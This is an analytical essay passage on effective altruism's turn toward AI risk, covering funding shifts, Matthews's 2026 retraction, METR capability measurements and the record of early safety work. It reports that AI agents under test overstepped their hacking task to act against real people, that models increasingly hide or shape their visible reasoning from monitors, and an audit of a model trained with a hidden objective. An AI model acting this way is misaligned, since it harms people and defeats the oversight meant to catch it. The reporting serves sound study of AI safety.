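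Later surveys went against Alexander's bet. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the series up to 2024. Global health and poverty dominated the early years, but AI risk rose steadily, and by 2024 the two were level at the top. About 70 per cent of respondents called each a top or near-top priority, and slightly more put AI at the very top (35 per cent against 30). The newer surveys ask how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, so their percentages cannot be compared with those from 2014. Alexander may still have been right about 2010 to 2015, for which no comparable figures exist.

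The 2024 respondents also divided up the movement's resources. Highly engaged respondents gave about 39 per cent to long-term causes, including catastrophic risks, and 30 per cent to helping people now. Less engaged respondents gave 30 per cent to long-term causes and 46 per cent to helping people now. People who travel to a conference are likely to be among the more engaged. If the same pattern held in 2015, Matthews could have accurately reported the mood at the Mountain View conference while Alexander was right about the average effective altruist.

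The largest funder changed more slowly. The Open Philanthropy Project later became Open Philanthropy and, in 2025, Coefficient Giving. According to an analysis that Longterm Wiki cites, it had given away about $2.8 billion by 2024, with $336 million of that, or 12 per cent, for AI safety. The pace then picked up. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its grants for technical AI safety research at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Total giving rose by over half in the same period, to more than $1 billion, so this one kind of AI work went from roughly 7 per cent of the total to roughly 15. (Matthews joined the organisation that year, to work on its fund for abundance and growth.)

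Funding for poverty did not fall in absolute terms. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants that year to help people and farm animals. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025, about fifteen times the $28 million it moved in the year before the conference. GiveWell expected to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026. The commitment in the title came from Coefficient Giving. The two organizations' totals overlap because GiveWell directs some of Coefficient Giving's money.

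People inside the movement have also found this hard to measure. The first version of *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a forum post that combined several funders' grant databases, suggested that AI and other long-term causes were crowding out funding for global health. Readers pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might lack half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and that GiveWell expected to give far more than the post assumed. The author withdrew some of the conclusions. In the corrected version, GiveWell's funding held steady while the movement's total grew, so GiveWell's share fell. GiveWell ended up giving well over the $350 million that one reader had quoted as its forecast for the year.

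Other parts of the movement turned more decisively towards AI, including 80,000 Hours, which was still known for earning to give in 2015 and shifted its focus in 2025. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo for a meeting of the movement's organisers, describes some people who expected effective altruism to fade away as AI safety became a movement of its own, and others who wanted it to refocus on "classic" causes such as global health and animal welfare. The memo supports neither view and proposes working to make the arrival of human-level AI go well in a broad sense, which includes addressing the welfare of AI systems and the danger of a few people gaining too much power. Matthews had feared in 2015 that poverty would become a minority interest, and ten years later its supporters were asking the movement to come back to it.

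Alexander's comparison with poverty spending has changed too. Coefficient Giving's $157 million alone is about 1/320 of his old $50 billion figure for poverty, or some thirty times the one ten-thousandth he described. A donor can still think AI is badly underfunded at that level, but can no longer use his ratio to argue for it.

### The big tent

Alexander also gave an answer that did not depend on counting. *Stop Adding Zeroes* ends with the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge's vision of a train carrying everyone in the world. Each passenger wants to get off at a different station. Whenever the driver speeds past somebody's stop, the others cheer because they expect to reach their own stops sooner, but the train then speeds past theirs as well. Alexander worried that Matthews wanted to rush past existential risk to reach animal welfare. Somebody else could use the same arguments against animal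 welfare, by asking how anyone can worry about chickens while millions of families live on the minimum wage.

Alexander counted anyone who made a good-faith effort to trust the calculations even a little as an effective altruist. He respected both people who gave more than he did to reduce existential risk and people who gave less.

The staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism made a similar argument on the movement's forum. They said people focused on AI were a minority and that GiveWell, Giving What We Can and others still worked mainly on the developing world. They also argued that people who care mostly about the distant future have a reason to fight poverty now, because healthier and better-educated people are more productive. The staff expected the benefits to reach later generations through stronger economies and less conflict.

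Kaufman's (2015) *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* made the best case for tolerance, partly because Kaufman thought the AI advocates were wrong, though not obviously wrong. The disagreement depended on hard questions, such as whether it matters morally to bring more people into existence, and whether researchers can make progress without feedback. He thought most of the people giving to AI risk would have spent the money on themselves if they had never heard of effective altruism. A few had switched from Oxfam to MIRI, but far more people had joined the movement and greatly increased their giving to poverty charities. Even someone who thinks AI safety research is a complete waste should therefore be glad that the movement exists.

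Kaufman had no figures for this, but it is plausible for individual donors in 2015. It is less plausible for a large foundation that has to divide a budget, and Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions". Conferences also have limited time when everyone is together, and a graduate who goes into AI safety is not available to run malaria trials.

Appealing to tolerance also doesn't resolve Matthews's objection, in the passages Alexander quoted, to how much of the movement's attention AI was getting. Matthews did not ask the movement to expel anybody, and people who agree that everyone belongs in it can still disagree about how much attention AI should get. He also objected to the vehemence of some attendees, and Alexander's standard supports him there, because someone who calls global poverty a rounding error isn't showing much respect for the people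 who give to it.

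## Bias, judgement and the record since 2015

Matthews made two accusations in his jibe about computer science majors saving the world with computer science. He questioned effective altruists' motives by contrasting their interests with "a desire to help actual people", in a line that The Chronicle of Philanthropy reprinted. He also thought the movement's narrow membership gave it "very real intellectual blinders", which people can have even if their motives are excellent.

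Carey complained that critics called people who worried about AI uninformed if they weren't computer scientists and self-promoting if they were. He described how three of the best-known advocates had come to the subject. Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI and switched to trying to make it safe. Bostrom began as a philosopher. Russell was already a professor of AI when he decided, during a sabbatical, that Yudkowsky had a point, though he found Yudkowsky's writing grating.

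This is a fair answer about motives. Yudkowsky gave up the project he had wanted to work on, and a professor of AI has little to gain from telling people that his field could end in disaster. It is a weaker answer about the blinkers. By Carey's own account, Russell took the idea seriously after reading Yudkowsky, so the two aren't independent witnesses. People who had looked into AI risk and found it silly also had less reason to fly to California for the conference, so the people Matthews met would have seemed close to unanimous whether the argument was good or bad. They shared assumptions too, for instance that a more intelligent machine could take power from people, and that adding up expected lives is the right way to compare causes. Coming to the subject from philosophy doesn't test either assumption.

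All of this is a reason to give less weight to the number of people who agreed, but not to think they were wrong. For that, Matthews needed objections to the argument itself, and Carey pointed out that he had spent only a paragraph on them.

### Research that might backfire

Matthews suspected that safety work would backfire. Carey replied that people were already doing much besides AI research, including rallying researchers, briefing politicians, working on strategy and forecasting the technology. Those doing technical research were mostly trying to advance safety faster than AI capabilities. Russell had recently suggested doing this through more work on what is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour, and less on fine-tuning deep neural networks. Carey thought it would be very odd if all these efforts made a catastrophe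 more likely and nobody could find a safer one.

It would be odd, but Matthews's worry doesn't require it. The good and bad effects add up, so one technique that greatly speeds up AI could outweigh many harmless meetings with politicians. Carey's answer also relied on researchers knowing in advance which work would help safety more than capability. The industry later committed fully to deep neural networks, and safety researchers largely followed.

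### Matthews's retraction

Matthews posted *The AI people have been right a lot* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 April 2026. By then he had left journalism for Coefficient Giving, whose AI safety grants were growing. He writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" in 2015. He says his mistake was to dismiss a technology that did not yet exist, and that taking it seriously allowed others to do important work.

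He names three people he remembers meeting that weekend. Chris Olah, then at Google, more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amanda Askell was working on a philosophy PhD and is now responsible for the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Buck Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal and went on to found Redwood Research, which Matthews considers perhaps the most interesting centre of technical safety work outside the big companies. (Two of the three were programmers who went on to try to save the world with computer science, so as a description his old joke has held up rather well.)

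Matthews thinks he was wrong to rule out the idea that AI would improve quickly and could transform society, which these people were all open to. He does not say that their estimates of the danger were right, and he points out that they disagreed with one another then and still do. Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved to full-time work on AI safety by 2015.

He blames two habits of thought. First, he had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, established institutions would be reacting to it. Computer scientists would be signing joint statements, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. None of that was happening, and he took this as evidence that AI wasn't such a big deal. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it. Second, he disliked anything that sounded like futurism. He thought of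 himself as a "grumpy empiricist" who could consider self-driving cars, because companies were already testing them, but not a machine able to outsmart people.

Matthews now gives much more credence to the people who were predicting transformative AI a decade ago, though he doesn't defer to them on everything. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts that the economy will grow by 30 per cent a year, but in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright. He also credits Alexander with expressing the movement's frustration with the Vox article "most eloquently and persuasively".

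In the essay, Matthews praises how Alexander argued but doesn't revisit the individual arguments about the wizard, the made-up probabilities or meta-charity. A cynic could apply Matthews's old argument about interests to his new job. I don't think that is a strong objection, since anyone can check what he says about AI's progress without trusting him.

### AI at the end of 2026

Matthews conceded only that AI would matter. That leaves open whether AI is dangerous and whether early safety work has made it less so. There is less evidence on the danger than on AI's importance, and less still on the effect of the safety work.

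There is little left to argue about on AI's importance. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

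The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

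Models are also worse at work that can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too.

AI is already speeding up its own development. METR investigated this at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, summarises what remains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic's AI capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as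 in the year before, and automation by AI is probably most of the reason the faster pace has continued. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace requires researchers to get through their work roughly ten times as fast, because they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments and the easy discoveries are made first. She calls this figure very uncertain, and outsiders can't check the redacted reasoning.

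The evidence of danger comes from watching AI systems misbehave. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given them internet access to make the test realistic. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of them.

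Developers try to catch this kind of behaviour by having one AI system watch another's actions and written reasoning, but this is getting harder. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. They also state that "alignment is not solved", meaning developers cannot guarantee that an AI system will behave as they intend.

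In 2015 Matthews could reasonably ask whether a machine might work as a tool with no aims of its own. That possibility is harder to believe now that agents have targeted real people during a test. But a few bad test runs don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and the 2026 evidence shows more clearly that control can fail than how severe the failure could be.

### What early safety work achieved

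In the forum discussion under Matthews's essay, commenters disagreed mainly about whether the people who had been right about AI had done any good. One commenter, who used to think AI was "a nothingburger", accepted that the safety community had predicted AI's progress better than he had, but doubted that it had changed AI's course. He argued that films such as *The Terminator* had made the idea of dangerous machines familiar long before, and that companies had commercial reasons to make their products reliable and to understand how they worked. As an outsider, he couldn't name a breakthrough by MIRI in 25 years or by Redwood in five. He thought the movement might have done more good if it had stuck to providing malaria nets and helping caged hens.

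Another commenter began as a global health researcher at Giving What We Can and once opposed 80,000 Hours' turn towards the long-term future. He now thought he had been wrong about much of that. He credited effective altruists with more and better-staffed government safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, training programmes for new researchers, and much policy work. He argued that many had accepted lower pay or less glamorous jobs to do this work, and that even if some of it would have happened anyway, it was better to have it sooner.

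A third person objected that these are all intermediate steps, whereas the sceptic had asked whether they reduce the danger. The defender replied that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is reasonable, but it means supporters can't claim success yet either.

They also argued about an interpretability experiment. Researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and its training data. The fourth could only send the model questions, as an outside auditor would, and failed. Supporters took this as a sign that interpretability tools can detect a misaligned model. The sceptic compared it to killing cancer cells in a petri dish, and suspected that the better-equipped teams had merely searched the training documents. Another commenter replied that, of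 those three teams, the ones allowed to use an interpretability technique had used it, and the one without it had searched the data. The experiment suggests that the tools can help find a planted fault, but it can't show that companies would have neglected them without effective altruists.

Alexander made his own list of achievements in 2023, after members of OpenAI's board with ties to effective altruism tried and failed to remove its chief executive. In *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* he counts anything that effective altruists funded or worked on, which is a much easier test than asking what would have happened without them. Some entries have aged badly, such as OpenAI's promise to devote 20 per cent of its resources to controlling future superintelligences. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible the next year. Other entries have lasted, including the British government's Frontier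 AI Taskforce, which became AISI, and the ARC Evals tests, whose developers became METR. Much of the public evidence about dangerous AI in 2026 comes from organisations that he credited the movement with helping to create or promote. That is probably the best case for early safety work, although measuring a danger reduces it only if somebody acts on the measurements.

The list also includes an achievement that critics count as a harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Paul Christiano, an effective altruist on OpenAI's safety team, was the lead author of the original paper. Alexander calls RLHF a technique for controlling AI and, in the same entry, "widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT". In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews, henryaj agrees that RLHF was important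 but argues that people worried about AI had helped turn a program that only continued text into a useful assistant, and so helped start the race they feared.

henryaj makes the same complaint about scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger. A few effective altruists worked these out early, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The most specific evidence comes from the journalist Karen Hao's account of OpenAI. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand chips, and Dario Amodei wanted to use all of them for a single language model. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work, and some preferred to go more gradually. Amodei later left to co-found Anthropic, which built powerful models of its own.

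It seems likely that Amodei made large language models arrive sooner, since others at OpenAI were reluctant. Nobody knows how much sooner, and henryaj admits that it might all have happened anyway. A forum commenter extended the accusation to earlier events, noting that people worried about AI had helped introduce DeepMind's founders to one another and had supported the creation of OpenAI, but he said he hadn't looked into the history enough to reach a verdict.

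Sceptics and critics can't both be completely right. If companies would have developed RLHF and interpretability without effective altruists, the movement deserves little credit for making AI safer and little blame for speeding it up. If effective altruists made a large difference, it could have been good or bad. Matthews raised the possibility of harm in 2015, in a single sentence about self-defeating research. Of his objections to AI work, this one has probably held up best, though he doesn't mention it in his retraction.

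Some claims about influence are even harder to test. *evalu's Shortform* argues that other people would eventually have taken up AI safety, but that Yudkowsky and the other early advocates gave the field a habit of careful reasoning. It says that without them, panic and popular slogans might have led talented people in useless directions. That could be true, but we can't observe how the field would have developed without them.

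Poverty charities may benefit unexpectedly from Anthropic's success. A commenter under Matthews's essay noted that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, roughly $37.8 billion at its valuation that spring. A tenth of that, spent on malaria nets at $5,000 per life saved, would save about 750,000 people if the charities could spend so much equally well. However, the co-founders have not yet given most of the money, and it comes from the company that henryaj accuses of speeding up the AI race.

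### Judging the bet by its result

Matthews calls the careers of Olah, Askell and Shlegeris a bet that paid off. But a bad bet can pay off, so AI's later importance doesn't settle whether he should have expected it in 2015. He did have some evidence at the time, because Carey told him that the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI arriving by some date between 2035 and 2050. Matthews could have doubted that estimate, but he had no good reason to treat the subject as frivolous when the people building the technology did not.

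Alexander's examples are also a biased sample. He admits that he doesn't remember everyone he met that weekend, and people who later became important are easier to remember. Others may have made the same bet and achieved nothing. The three careers are also little evidence about his imagined $1,000 for MIRI, since none of the three made their name there, and he doesn't credit MIRI with any research result in his 2023 list.

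People who expect every new technology to change the world will be right about the one that does. Matthews knows this, and mentions Maxwell Tabarrok's review of predictions by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists active in the 1990s whose speculation about the future went badly wrong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropians' mailing list, which makes the example more relevant to this community than he suggests. A fair judgement of how far to trust the community has to include its failures as well as its success on AI.

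Short-term forecasts are a better test, because people make a lot of them and soon find out if they were wrong. Matthews cites the predictions that Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, made at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. The predictions were very accurate, except that both forecasters expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 report on the speed of AI progress had struck many people as extreme, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. When Matthews wrote, actual investment was on track to reach $650 to $700 billion.

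Early in 2026 Cotra forecast that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. A month later METR estimated about 12 hours for a new Claude model, more than double the previous best, and she published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours. Her original forecast, which she had come to think was too low, now looks about right, although the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks.
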